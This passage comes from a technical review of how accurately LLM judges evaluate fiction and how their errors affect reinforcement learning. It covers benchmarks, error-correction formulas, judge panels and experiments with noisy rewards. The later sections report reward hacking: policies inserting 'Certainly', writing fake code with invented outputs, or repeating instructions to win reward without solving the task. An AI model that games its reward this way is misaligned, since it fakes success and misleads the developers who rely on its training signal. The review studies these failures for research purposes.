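The headline figures exaggerate the gap, because 73% is the best of ten judges and 54% is the average of 14 judges over two languages. These comparisons are closer to like for like:

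| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench, English | WritingPreferenceBench, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best off-the-shelf judge | 73.1% | 68.7% | 62.7% |
| Average judge | 66.9% | 55.5% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% | 49.3% | 52.0% |
| o4-mini | 70.0% | 56.6% | 43.5% |

A real difference remains. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini took both tests, and in English they scored 22 and 13 points lower on WritingPreferenceBench.

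Ying and colleagues attribute the low scores on WritingPreferenceBench to the removal of objective mistakes, which leaves judges with only matters of taste. That may be part of the explanation, but mistakes didn't usually decide the LitBench pairs either, and LitBench controls length more strictly. WritingPreferenceBench also selected clear cases, which should have made it easier. Its evaluators saw a wide gap in quality in most pairs, while some LitBench winners led by only a few votes.

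The source of the labels is a more likely cause. LitBench labels combine the votes of many readers, who seem to like twists, jokes and a clear plot. The WritingPreferenceBench labels come from three people following guidelines that penalise predictable, formulaic and overly ornate writing. Language models wrote all the texts in that benchmark, and expert writers' edits suggest that judges favour some of the habits such guidelines penalise. This would explain why some judges score below 50%, and as low as 17% on the English scripts.

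The LitBench judges' scores may also be somewhat inflated. Fein and colleagues chose the prompt for each family of models by testing several on 500 Reddit pairs, and half of the candidate prompts told the judge to predict which story would get more upvotes. Some of the judges are also recent enough that their training data could include the Reddit threads. The order of the texts may have affected the results of Ying and colleagues, who don't mention swapping it.

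A cleaner test would have Reddit readers and trained evaluators label the same pairs. Without that, it's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the raters and how much from the texts.

### Rubrics

Adding a rubric barely changed the average for the off-the-shelf judges in LongJudgeBench, which rose from 57.7% to 57.8%. GPT-5.2 gained 4.6 points, but six of the other seven judges got slightly worse and one stayed the same. Most models can probably name originality and a convincing voice as qualities of a good story without a rubric. The difficulty is recognising these qualities in a particular text and deciding how much each should count.

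Training models to write their own rubrics and judge by them may help more. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained one 8-billion-parameter model to write criteria for each prompt and another to judge by them. Both earned a reward when the verdict matched the human preference. The pair scored 63.2% on WritingPreferenceBench, above the average off-the-shelf judge but below the best one. An earlier system, whose two models learned separately from examples, scored 60.3%.

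### Reasoning

Having a judge reason before its verdict has no consistent effect on its accuracy. On WritingPreferenceBench, Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between a judge's reasoning ability and its accuracy. Turning on thinking raised Qwen3-32B's score on LongJudgeBench by 2.3 points, a gain that could be due to chance.

In LitBench, training a generative reward model to write an explanation before choosing a story lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%. The explanations it was trained on came from GPT-4.1, which scored only 70% on the same test, so the model may have picked up GPT-4.1's weaker judgment.

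Imitating human explanations didn't help either. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to copy human critiques of chat answers, and the model's accuracy on LitBench fell from 67.0% to 63.8%. Accuracy rose to 69.6% with the paper's full method, which instead rewards the model for correct verdicts and for critiques that cover the points a human would raise. The same method raised Gemma's accuracy from 59.6% to 65.2% on the Chatbot Arena part of the Writing Quality Benchmark.

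Researchers at Alibaba got a larger benefit from reasoning. For *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), professional screenwriters labelled more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations. Gemini 2.5 Pro explained its choice for each pair, and the researchers kept an explanation only if the verdict agreed with the screenwriter's whichever continuation came first, which left about 1,400 pairs. A judge trained on these explanations, and then by reinforcement learning on the harder pairs, agreed with the screenwriters on 68% of 500 test pairs, compared with 54% for a standard reward model. The reinforcement learning stage added about five to six percentage points.

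These results suggest that training a fiction judge to copy explanations works poorly, and that reasoning helps more when training also rewards correct verdicts. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because rewarding correct verdicts alone barely changed Gemma's LitBench score.

### Training, and whether 81.8% carries over

Training on the right preferences has the largest effect. Llama-3.1-8B scored 58% on LitBench without further training, while the trained reward model of the same size scored 78%. The gain is much smaller when stories are only part of the training data. The best Gemma model in *EnGRICH* was trained on 60,000 pairs that included LitBench stories alongside chat, code and maths, and it gained less than three points.

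RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a generative reward model that reasons before choosing, scored 81.8% on WritingPreferenceBench. This is the most impressive result for a judge that didn't train on the benchmark's own kind of data. It is one model's result in one language, although the abstract of *Beyond Correctness* presents it as the accuracy of generative reward models in general. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and two related models scored between 50% and 63%.

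The published results also appear to contain errors. The paper's text gives the best Chinese score for a generative reward model as 64.5%, not 73.3%, and its discussion puts the top bilingual reward model at only 62.5%. Two unrelated reward models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying mistake. The 81.8% result should count for less until someone reproduces it, though these problems don't show that it is wrong.

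On LitBench, a 14-billion-parameter model from the same RM-R1 family scored 65.1%, slightly below Gemma-3-12B, which had no extra training. This is only indirect evidence about the 7-billion-parameter model, which might do better. Still, it would be surprising if the smaller model had a general ability to recognise good fiction that the larger one lacked.

Other trained models have transferred badly too. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on choosing the best of four stories, where guessing gives 25%. The reward model trained on expert edits, which did so well on the Writing Quality Benchmark, scored 24.0%. GPT-4o scored 66.3%, and the paper's own model, trained on about 100,000 story pairs, scored 75.0%. The labels somewhat favour language model judges, because four language models voted on most of the winners before people checked the results, but this can't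 fully explain why the model trained on expert edits did no better than chance.

A reward model's accuracy on a public benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will rank a particular policy's stories. Until a developer has tested a judge on the policy's own drafts, 60% to 65% agreement is a more cautious starting estimate than 78% or 82%.

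## Turning an agreement rate into an error rate for the reward

Some disagreements between a judge and a human rater are the human's mistake, so counting all of them as the judge's errors overstates its error rate. On MT-Bench, correcting for the labelers' mistakes lowers GPT-4's estimated error rate from 15% to about 6%. But the correction assumes that people and the judge make mistakes independently. If they share a preference, such as a liking for long answers, the corrected rate is too low.

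### Correcting for human error

Suppose that each pair has one answer that most of the target raters prefer. Each human picks that answer with probability q, and the judge picks it with probability j. As in the MT-Bench discussion, human-human agreement is then

h = q² + (1 − q)²

The judge and a single human agree when both pick it or both miss it, so their agreement rate is

a = qj + (1 − q)(1 − j)

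A developer can measure h and a, and then solve for the other two:

2q − 1 = √(2h − 1)

2j − 1 = (2a − 1) / √(2h − 1)

On MT-Bench with ties excluded, h = 0.81 again gives q ≈ 0.89, and a = 0.85 then gives j ≈ 0.94, an error rate of about 6%. Because the vote samples were small, this estimate has a standard error of about two percentage points even if all the votes were independent.

The same calculation works for writing. The reward model trained on expert edits matched the nine writers' preferences 66% of the time and disagreed with them 34% of the time. If those writers agreed with each other 77% to 84% of the time, as the earlier expert raters did, the model's error rate was 28% to 31%. The writers may have agreed less often than that, because they were comparing versions of one machine draft, which would make the model's error rate even lower.

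Many studies skip this step. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), for example, treats the human label as the truth when it measures a judge's errors. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) does make such a correction, to estimate a judge's accuracy against people from its accuracy against another model's labels. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a more general version in which people wrongly accept and wrongly reject answers at different rates. They point out that when the human error rate is unknown, one label per item isn't enough, and researchers need repeated ratings or expert adjudication. This applies to Chatbot Arena, where each comparison gets one vote and the voters' error rate is unknown.

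### Where the correction goes wrong

The formulas assume that human and judge errors are independent, that all pairs are equally hard, and that nobody calls a tie.

If people and the judge share a bias, their errors are not independent. In an invented example, the longer answer is the worse one in 20% of pairs, and a shared preference for length means that each human and the judge are right on only 30% of those pairs. On the rest, they are right 90% of the time. The judge is then right on 78% of all pairs. Its agreement with a human is 77%, the same as human-human agreement, and the formula turns this into an accuracy of 87%. The estimated error rate is therefore 13%, when the true rate is 22%. The formula has roughly recovered how often the judge picks the answer most people prefer, even though that answer is usually the worse one in the pairs affected by the bias.

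Differences in difficulty between pairs change the average error rate little, but they make the error rate on hard pairs higher than the average. Suppose half of the MT-Bench pairs are so easy that everyone agrees on them. To match the published averages, humans would have to agree with each other 62% of the time on the other half, and GPT-4 would have to agree with humans 70% of the time. GPT-4's overall error rate would then be about 5%, close to the first estimate, but all of its errors would be on the hard half, where it would be wrong 9% of the time.

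GPT-4's actual agreement with humans on the most closely matched models was also about 70%. Converting that figure into an error rate requires knowing how often humans agree with each other on the same pairs. If they agree 62% of the time, GPT-4's error rate is 9%. At 70% it is 18%, and at 81%, the average for the whole benchmark, it is 25%.

The correction is especially sensitive to errors in the human agreement rate when people agree only slightly more often than chance. The reward model from LitBench matched online readers 58% of the time. If those readers agreed with each other 55% of the time, the model's corrected accuracy would be 75%, and if they agreed 53% of the time, it would be 83%. A developer who can't measure agreement between humans to within a few points should probably report the uncorrected figure too.

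Ties weaken the reward even when the judge's other verdicts are good. In Han and Kim's study, the five judges called ties on 12% to 22% of comparisons, although the voter had picked a winner in all of them. Non-tie agreement excludes these ties, so it doesn't measure this loss.

### The signal factor

The next step is to convert the error rate into the share of the true reward difference that reaches the policy. Take a judge that marks each draft as good or bad. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, define

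J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A false positive is a bad draft that the judge accepts, and a false negative is a good draft that it rejects. If a judge accepts 30% of bad drafts and rejects 10% of good ones, good drafts get an average reward of 0.9 and bad ones 0.3. The difference, J, is 0.6, whereas the true difference is 1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, explains that only J matters here because the false-positive rate adds a constant to the average reward, which disappears when training subtracts the group's mean. This is exact if training only subtracts the mean, but dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor.

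J can be low even when accuracy is high. If 90% of drafts are good, a judge that accepts every draft is right 90% of the time but has a J of 0. Choi and colleagues found a milder case with multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it checked GPT-5.5's answers, about 80% of which were correct. But it separated right from wrong answers so poorly that using it to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy would have required about four times as many human labels as checking a random sample by hand.

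When a pairwise judge chooses the worse draft, it also rejects the better one, so both error rates equal e and J = 1 − 2e. If the judge calls ties on a share t of pairs and each tied draft gets half a win, J falls to (1 − t)(1 − 2e), where e is the error rate on the remaining pairs.

The table gives J with every disagreement counted as the judge's error. The last column shows what J would be if the human labels were right 89% of the time, as estimated for MT-Bench.

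| Agreement | Example | J, uncorrected | J if labels are 89% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | GPT-4 on MT-Bench | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 73% | Best off-the-shelf judge on LitBench | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 65% | Upper end of the cautious estimate for a policy's own stories | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 54% | Average judge on WritingPreferenceBench | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The last column is only an illustration for the three writing rows, because their labels come from other raters, and in two cases from pooled ratings. But it shows that the correction multiplies J by a constant, so it can't help much when a judge is close to guessing. Below 50% agreement, J is negative and the reward more often favors the response that raters liked less. On the edited paragraphs in LAMP, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 chose the version experts preferred only about 40% of the time (J of about −0.2).

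### A group of eight drafts

Suppose the policy writes eight drafts of a story, and the judge compares every pair once, for 28 comparisons. Each draft's reward is its win rate against the other seven. *Tournament-GRPO* uses this kind of reward as one of its baselines. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) shows the judge each pair in both orders, which would double the calls to 56.

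With a perfect judge, the best draft wins all seven comparisons and the worst wins none. If the judge errs at random on a fraction e of pairs, the best draft's expected win rate is 1 − e and the worst draft's is e. The expected gap between the two rates is 1 − 2e, which is J.

Seven comparisons are few, so the actual win rates vary a lot. The sampling error of the best or worst draft's win rate is √(e(1 − e)/7):

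| Judge's accuracy on pairs | Expected gap (J) | Sampling error of one win rate | Best draft finishes above worst | Best draft finishes below worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.70 | 0.13 | over 99% | under 1% |
| 73% | 0.46 | 0.17 | 93% | 2% |
| 65% | 0.30 | 0.18 | 80% | 9% |
| 54% | 0.08 | 0.19 | 52% | 30% |

In the remaining cases, the two drafts tie. A judge with 73% accuracy nearly always separates the best draft from the worst, but it ranks the drafts between them much less reliably. The expected gap between neighbours in the ranking is J/7, or about 0.07 for this judge, with a sampling error of about 0.25.

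At 54%, the noise in a single group is much larger than the signal. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because it enlarges both the signal and the noise. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise. Over 1,000 groups, the sampling error of the average gap between best and worst falls to about 0.01, so even a J of 0.08 would be clear. Rad and colleagues accordingly predict that a lower J mainly slows learning, as long as J stays above zero.

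Systematic errors don't average out in this way. If a judge dislikes second-person narration, more comparisons only measure that dislike more precisely.

A knockout tournament needs fewer comparisons, finding a winner among eight drafts with seven. But the best draft must win three rounds, which happens 61% of the time with an 85% judge, 39% with a 73% judge and 16% with a 54% judge. Picking at random would find it 12.5% of the time. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) used such tournaments to compare judges trained in different ways. On creative writing, the best judge's selections had a win rate 7.6 percentage points higher than those of a judge trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 5 decided those wins, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer the selected drafts.

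Win rates aren't always better than separate scores, either. Landesberg had GPT-4.1-mini choose the best of four answers for 100 prompts. Comparing all six pairs gave 12% of the largest possible improvement over a random choice, while scoring each answer separately gave 26%. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, the figures were 69% and 80%. Both samples are small, but a developer should test the whole reward calculation on groups of drafts before relying on a judge's pairwise accuracy.

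### Why a policy's drafts are harder to judge

Drafts from one policy are often close in quality, so a judge's accuracy on easier pairs can overstate how well it ranks them. Landesberg measured this inflation. Excluding ties, GPT-5's scores ranked two answers correctly 67.6% of the time when both came from capable set-ups. Adding deliberately unhelpful answers to the pool raised that figure to 88.2% and the same judge's apparent J from 0.35 to 0.76.

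When GPT-5 compared answers directly, its accuracy was 66.3% on pairs with close reference scores and 94.1% on pairs with scores that were far apart. A small pilot was closer to training conditions because it used four answers from the same model for each of 24 prompts. Picking answers by GPT-4.1-mini's scores achieved only 2% of the possible improvement over picking at random. That exact figure is unreliable because the pilot had so few prompts and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference labels.

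Errors on close pairs do less harm than this suggests, because the two drafts are nearly equal in quality. Suppose a judge is right 55% of the time on neighbouring drafts in the group of eight, and five points more often for each further step between them, up to 85% for the best against the worst. Its average accuracy is 65%, but the expected gap between the best and worst drafts is 0.40, compared with 0.30 if it made the same number of errors at random across all pairs. This advantage disappears if all eight drafts are about equally good, since every pair is then hard to judge. That may happen more often as training makes the policy's drafts more alike.

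### Adding more judges

If one judge is too noisy, several can vote instead. The majority vote of nine independent judges, each right 60% of the time, is right 73% of the time, which raises J from 0.20 to 0.47.

Real judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

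effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the judges have k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) effective votes. On 1,000 pairs of answers with a known winner, φ was 0.44, so the nine judges had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about 2.0, effective votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.3.

If two independent judges are each right 60% of the time and a coin toss settles their disagreements, their joint verdict is still right 60% of the time. Three such judges deciding by majority vote would be right 65% of the time. The number of effective votes is only a rough guide to how well a majority performs, but most of the expected gain from 60% to 73% would probably not appear.

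Kohli's accuracy results fit this. On the same pairs, the panel's majority was right 92.7% of the time and the best single judge 95.5%. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right 99.5% of the time. On one of three sets of reasoning questions, the panel was wrong on 9% of the items where all nine judges agreed. Weighting the judges by accuracy barely helped, and asking them to reason first made their errors more alike. Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem either, since the judges in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different companies.

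These tasks had reference answers, so the correlation on fiction could be different. Votes on chat show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Han and Kim found that when three judges from different companies all picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The judges may share biases, or the voters may have made errors. If voters pick the more popular answer only 75% of the time, three otherwise independent judges with similar agreement rates would all disagree with the voter on about 15% of comparisons. The majority vote of all five judges in the study agreed with voters no better than the best single judge did (kappa of 0.27 compared with 0.30).

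A panel can also make a shared bias worse. On LAMP, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 each chose the experts' preferred version roughly 40% of the time. If nine judges each did so 40% of the time and their errors were otherwise independent, the majority would choose that version only 27% of the time.

It is therefore often better to spend money on human labels to find the best single judge than on extra judges. With 400 labelled pairs, a judge's agreement rate has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a judge with 70% agreement from one with 60%. If several raters label each pair, the same data can also be used to calculate how often humans agree with each other, which is required for the correction.

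## How much reward error reinforcement learning tolerates

Reinforcement learning can tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment, reversing the rewards on 30% of training groups lowered a coding model's score by about two percentage points. But a single error that the policy can exploit may ruin training, even if the error is rare at first. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which answers the errors favour.

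### Early evidence from preference training

InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, showed that training on preferences works with noisy labels. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), labelers ranked several answers to each prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained GPT-3 on the reward model's scores. Pairs of labelers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. The reward model predicted a labeler's choice 72.4% of the time, or 69.6% for labelers whose rankings it hadn't trained on. Correcting the 72.4% for labeler mistakes, as in the previous section, gives the reward model an error rate of about 17%, about the same as a single labeler's.

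Although InstructGPT was trained on noisy human preferences, labelers preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Nearly half of the prompts asked for generated text, such as a short story, so this is useful evidence from outside maths and code. It isn't a clean test of noise tolerance, because the model had first learned from answers written by people, and no version was trained on noise-free preferences for comparison.

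Training for longer on an imperfect reward can make a model worse. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human raters and had it label the training data for smaller reward models. They then trained policies on the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and fell. This is overoptimization, and for reinforcement learning the large model's score roughly followed

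true score = d(α − β log d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, measures how far the policy has moved, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The true score peaks when log d = α/β − 1, and a developer who watches only the judge's score will miss this peak. A reward model with a smaller β allows more training before quality falls.

### Random, systematic and exploitable error

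A judge that picks the worse of two drafts on 20% of pairs can be making random, systematic or exploitable errors. If the misjudged drafts have nothing else in common, the errors are random, and the policy can't learn anything from them. If the judge undervalues every story told in the second person, the errors are systematic, because they depend on a feature of the draft. If the judge overvalues obscure metaphors and the policy already writes some, the errors are exploitable, because the policy can raise its reward by writing more.

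*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) introduced the distinction between random and systematic error in this setting, and Gupta and Joshi applied it to the 58 studies in their survey. Those studies mostly concern verifiers, programs or models that mark an answer right or wrong.

Some systematic errors are hard to exploit. In one study in the survey, incomplete unit tests accepted some incorrect programs, which inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. The share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 steps. A judge that scores every horror story wrongly would similarly give the policy little to exploit, because the user chooses the genre.

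### Flipping rewards at random

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. The policy wrote 16 programs for each problem, and each program's reward was the share of three unit tests it passed. Each time a problem came up, the researchers chose at random, with a fixed probability, whether to reverse the test results for all 16 programs, so that the worst programs earned the most. They then used correct tests to evaluate the policy on 90 other problems.

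| Groups with reversed rewards | Signal factor J | Best score | Change from clean training, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 90.0% | | |
| 10% | 0.8 | 89.4% | −0.6 | −2.6 to +1.4 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 89.6% | −0.4 | −2.0 to +1.2 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 88.0% | −2.1 | −3.7 to −0.4 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 81.7% | −8.3 | −13.7 to −3.0 |
| 50% | 0 | 59.9% | −30.1 | −48.1 to −12.2 |

Each row averages the best scores of three to six runs, which slightly overstates performance. Averaging two fixed late checkpoints instead gives a similar result, with losses below one point at error rates up to 20% and about two points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than those losses. At 20%, the interval for the late checkpoints runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, and it does not include the uncertainty from testing on only 90 problems. Plesner and colleagues explicitly decline to infer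 a general threshold from these results.

The policy scored 48.7% before training, so it improved even when half the groups had reversed rewards. It probably improved because the researchers never reversed the penalty for omitting a properly marked code block, so the policy still learned to format its answers.

Reversing a whole group's rewards is a mild form of error because it exactly reverses that group's update. When the reversal rate is p, the average update still points in the right direction, at 1 − 2p of its full strength. A judge of fiction is more likely to misjudge only some of the drafts in a group. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of individual programs or individual test results, the best scores of Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B fell by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Reversing 10% of whole groups lowered them by less than one point. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, but individual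 flips lowered scores more in both models.

Group-relative training may explain part of it. If all 16 programs pass every test, their rewards are equal and the policy should learn nothing from the problem. Reversing every reward in the group keeps them equal. But if only one program's reward flips from 1 to 0, dividing by the small standard deviation gives that program an advantage of −3.9 and each of the others +0.26. With a 10% flip rate, at least one of the 16 rewards flips 81% of the time, so problems the policy has already mastered keep producing large updates in random directions.

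A smaller test suggests that training also tolerates whole-group errors outside code. On graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3 8B's score rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with clean rewards and to 60.3% with rewards reversed in 30% of groups. Each setting was run once.

### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Rad and colleagues explain this tolerance with a simple model of one prompt whose possible answers are either good or bad. If p is the probability that the policy gives a bad answer, group-relative training changes p at the rate

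dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of J, the signal factor, decides the direction. Bad answers die out when J is above zero and take over when it is below zero. At exactly zero, the policy drifts. When Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python code with injected errors, its accuracy on new problems rose or fell with the sign of J, as predicted.

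Reward errors can greatly slow a policy's learning without reversing it. If a verifier wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers at the same rate e, the time needed to remove the last bad answers is, in the model, proportional to √(e(1 − e))/(1 − 2e). This time is about three times as long at a 30% error rate as at 10%, and 6.5 times as long at 40%. A training run of fixed length could therefore end with much lower accuracy, which fits the sharp drop at 40% in the coding experiment.

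Results from fixed training budgets support this. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, the policy in Rad and colleagues' experiments scored 16.0 when false negatives dominated and 14.6 when false positives did, compared with 20.8 for clean training. In another study in the survey, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study penalized the policy for moving away from the starting model and left out clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can move the policy. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points. When training includes a penalty like this one, the policy settles at a level that depends on J, so even unlimited training may not close the gap.

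In Rad and colleagues' model, when several good answers exist, the policy also converges on whichever was most likely at the start of training, even if the reward is perfect. That is fine for a programming problem, where users need only one correct program, but a fiction model that behaved this way would write nearly the same story for every user who gave it the same prompt.

### What the mathematics results can support

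In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and reversed the rewards on a random share of them. With 40% reversed, the model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, rose from about 5% to a best of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards. Training failed when 50% were reversed.

A second experiment in the same paper makes this tolerance less impressive. Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded the model for using phrases such as "we know that" and "first, I need to". The model's score rose from 5% to a peak of 70.2%, then fell because it reasoned for so long that it ran out of space to answer. So most of the gain didn't require a reward that depended on whether the answers were right. Checking the answers added only 5.6 points to the best score. By this comparison, reversing 40%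 of the rewards removed 3.8 of those points, or about two thirds of what accurate rewards had added.

Other results also suggest that MATH-500 is a poor test of noise tolerance for Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One possible reason is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain this explains.

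Llama-3.1-8B also tolerated much less noise in Lv and colleagues' experiment. With 30% of rewards reversed, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero, while the same error rate did not harm another language model of similar size. J was still 0.4, so Rad and colleagues' model predicts slower learning but no collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference between the two language models to Llama's weaker reasoning before training.

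### When the same error repeats

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier reports that a model could learn almost as well from wrong reference answers as from correct ones. They rechecked the data behind those reports and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again on problems whose reference answers were all wrong. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points below that of a model trained on correct answers, and about the same as that of a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

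The average loss across the benchmarks grew steadily, from 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. Five training methods meant to be more stable or more robust to noise didn't help consistently. With half the answers wrong, all five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary training on clean data. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe.

They found similar losses from human mistakes. In a random sample of 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, 62% contained errors. Models trained on the original sample were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on a corrected version. The models had between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to small models. Still, "destructive" seems too strong for a loss of that size when most of the tasks contained errors.

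Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two sides by distinguishing random errors from consistent ones. When researchers flip rewards at random, a right answer still earns the reward more often than a wrong one, as long as they flip fewer than half. A wrong reference answer, by contrast, rewards the same mistake every time. In Zhu and Kang's maths data, the wrong answers also came from the model they were training, so it could earn the reward by repeating mistakes it already tended to make. This made its average reward during training about two and a half times as high as on clean data.

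That is closer to the situation in fiction than random flips are. Off-the-shelf judges often prefer machine-like prose, which a policy writes by default, to expert edits. If a judge rewards clichés that the policy already uses, the policy will score highly without changing much, and more training prompts won't correct the error.

### Exploitable errors

Egashira and colleagues tested different kinds of reward error on the same task. The models had to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and show their working. A program could check every answer exactly, so the researchers could add errors to the reward and still measure true accuracy. The table shows accuracy on new problems after training. Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% right when sampled at the training temperature.

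| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

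The random errors did limited damage, although OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false negatives mostly slowed training, because the models learned to avoid whatever the verifier rejected. For example, Qwen learned to reply in Chinese when the verifier rejected every answer in English.

The false positives were worse. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of otherwise ordinary solutions. Nearly every answer then earned the full reward, which left little signal for further improvement. With "python", the models learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. This was rewarded even though it almost never gave the right number.

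The "python" result also shows where J is unreliable. This verifier never rejected a right answer, so J was 1 minus the false-positive rate and could not fall below zero. Rad and colleagues' model therefore predicts that, at worst, learning will stop, but accuracy fell from 20.6% to 0.6%. The model assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to earn a reward, whereas here one style of answer always earned it. Ordinary step-by-step solutions earned it only when they were right, which was about a fifth of the time at first, so training moved the policy towards the other style.

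Few answers contained "python" before training, so the verifier was initially very accurate and there was little sign of the problem to come. In another test, Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, either too high or too low. This halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward but made the final result worse, apparently because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

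The researchers trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. They could partly predict the outcome from how common the phrase was before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than other answers to the same question. Common phrases that went with worse answers led to collapse. When the verifier rewarded "reason step by", for example, the model repeated its instructions instead of solving the problem. Phrases that went with better answers usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases that went with worse answers tended to disappear, and training continued almost normally.

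A developer could make similar measurements for fiction before training by collecting a few hundred of the policy's drafts and finding the features that the judge overrates compared with expert writers. They would then check how often each feature appears and whether it correlates with better or worse stories. A common feature that correlates with worse stories is the most dangerous. This method would miss exploits of the judge that emerge only during training, but it requires no training run.

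Some errors are harder to exploit:

- An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it never found the error and learned almost normally.
- When "python" earned the reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word.
- When the verifier accepted every answer within a certain range of lengths, the models usually had trouble hitting the range, and training was only slower. A judge that simply prefers longer stories would be easier to exploit, since the policy only has to keep writing.

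Using an accurate verifier at every tenth step also helped, and most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse took an accurate verifier at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the habit that triggered the error and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. For fiction, the closest equivalent to an accurate verifier is a panel of expert writers, and few developers could afford to have one rate drafts even at every tenth step.

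### Training on a real judge's errors

Real judges make a mix of these errors, and training on their verdicts has gone worse than their accuracy would suggest. Gupta and Joshi cite *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for judges that compare an answer with a reference answer. Training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

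If a judge with 81% accuracy makes both kinds of error equally often, its J is 0.62. Reversing 20% of whole groups at random gives almost the same J, and in the coding experiment doing so lowered performance by less than a point. The tasks and policies differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the gap in results is what we would expect if many of the judges' errors were systematic. The judges probably differed in more than accuracy, so the range between 81% and 92% is better treated as a warning than as an accuracy threshold.

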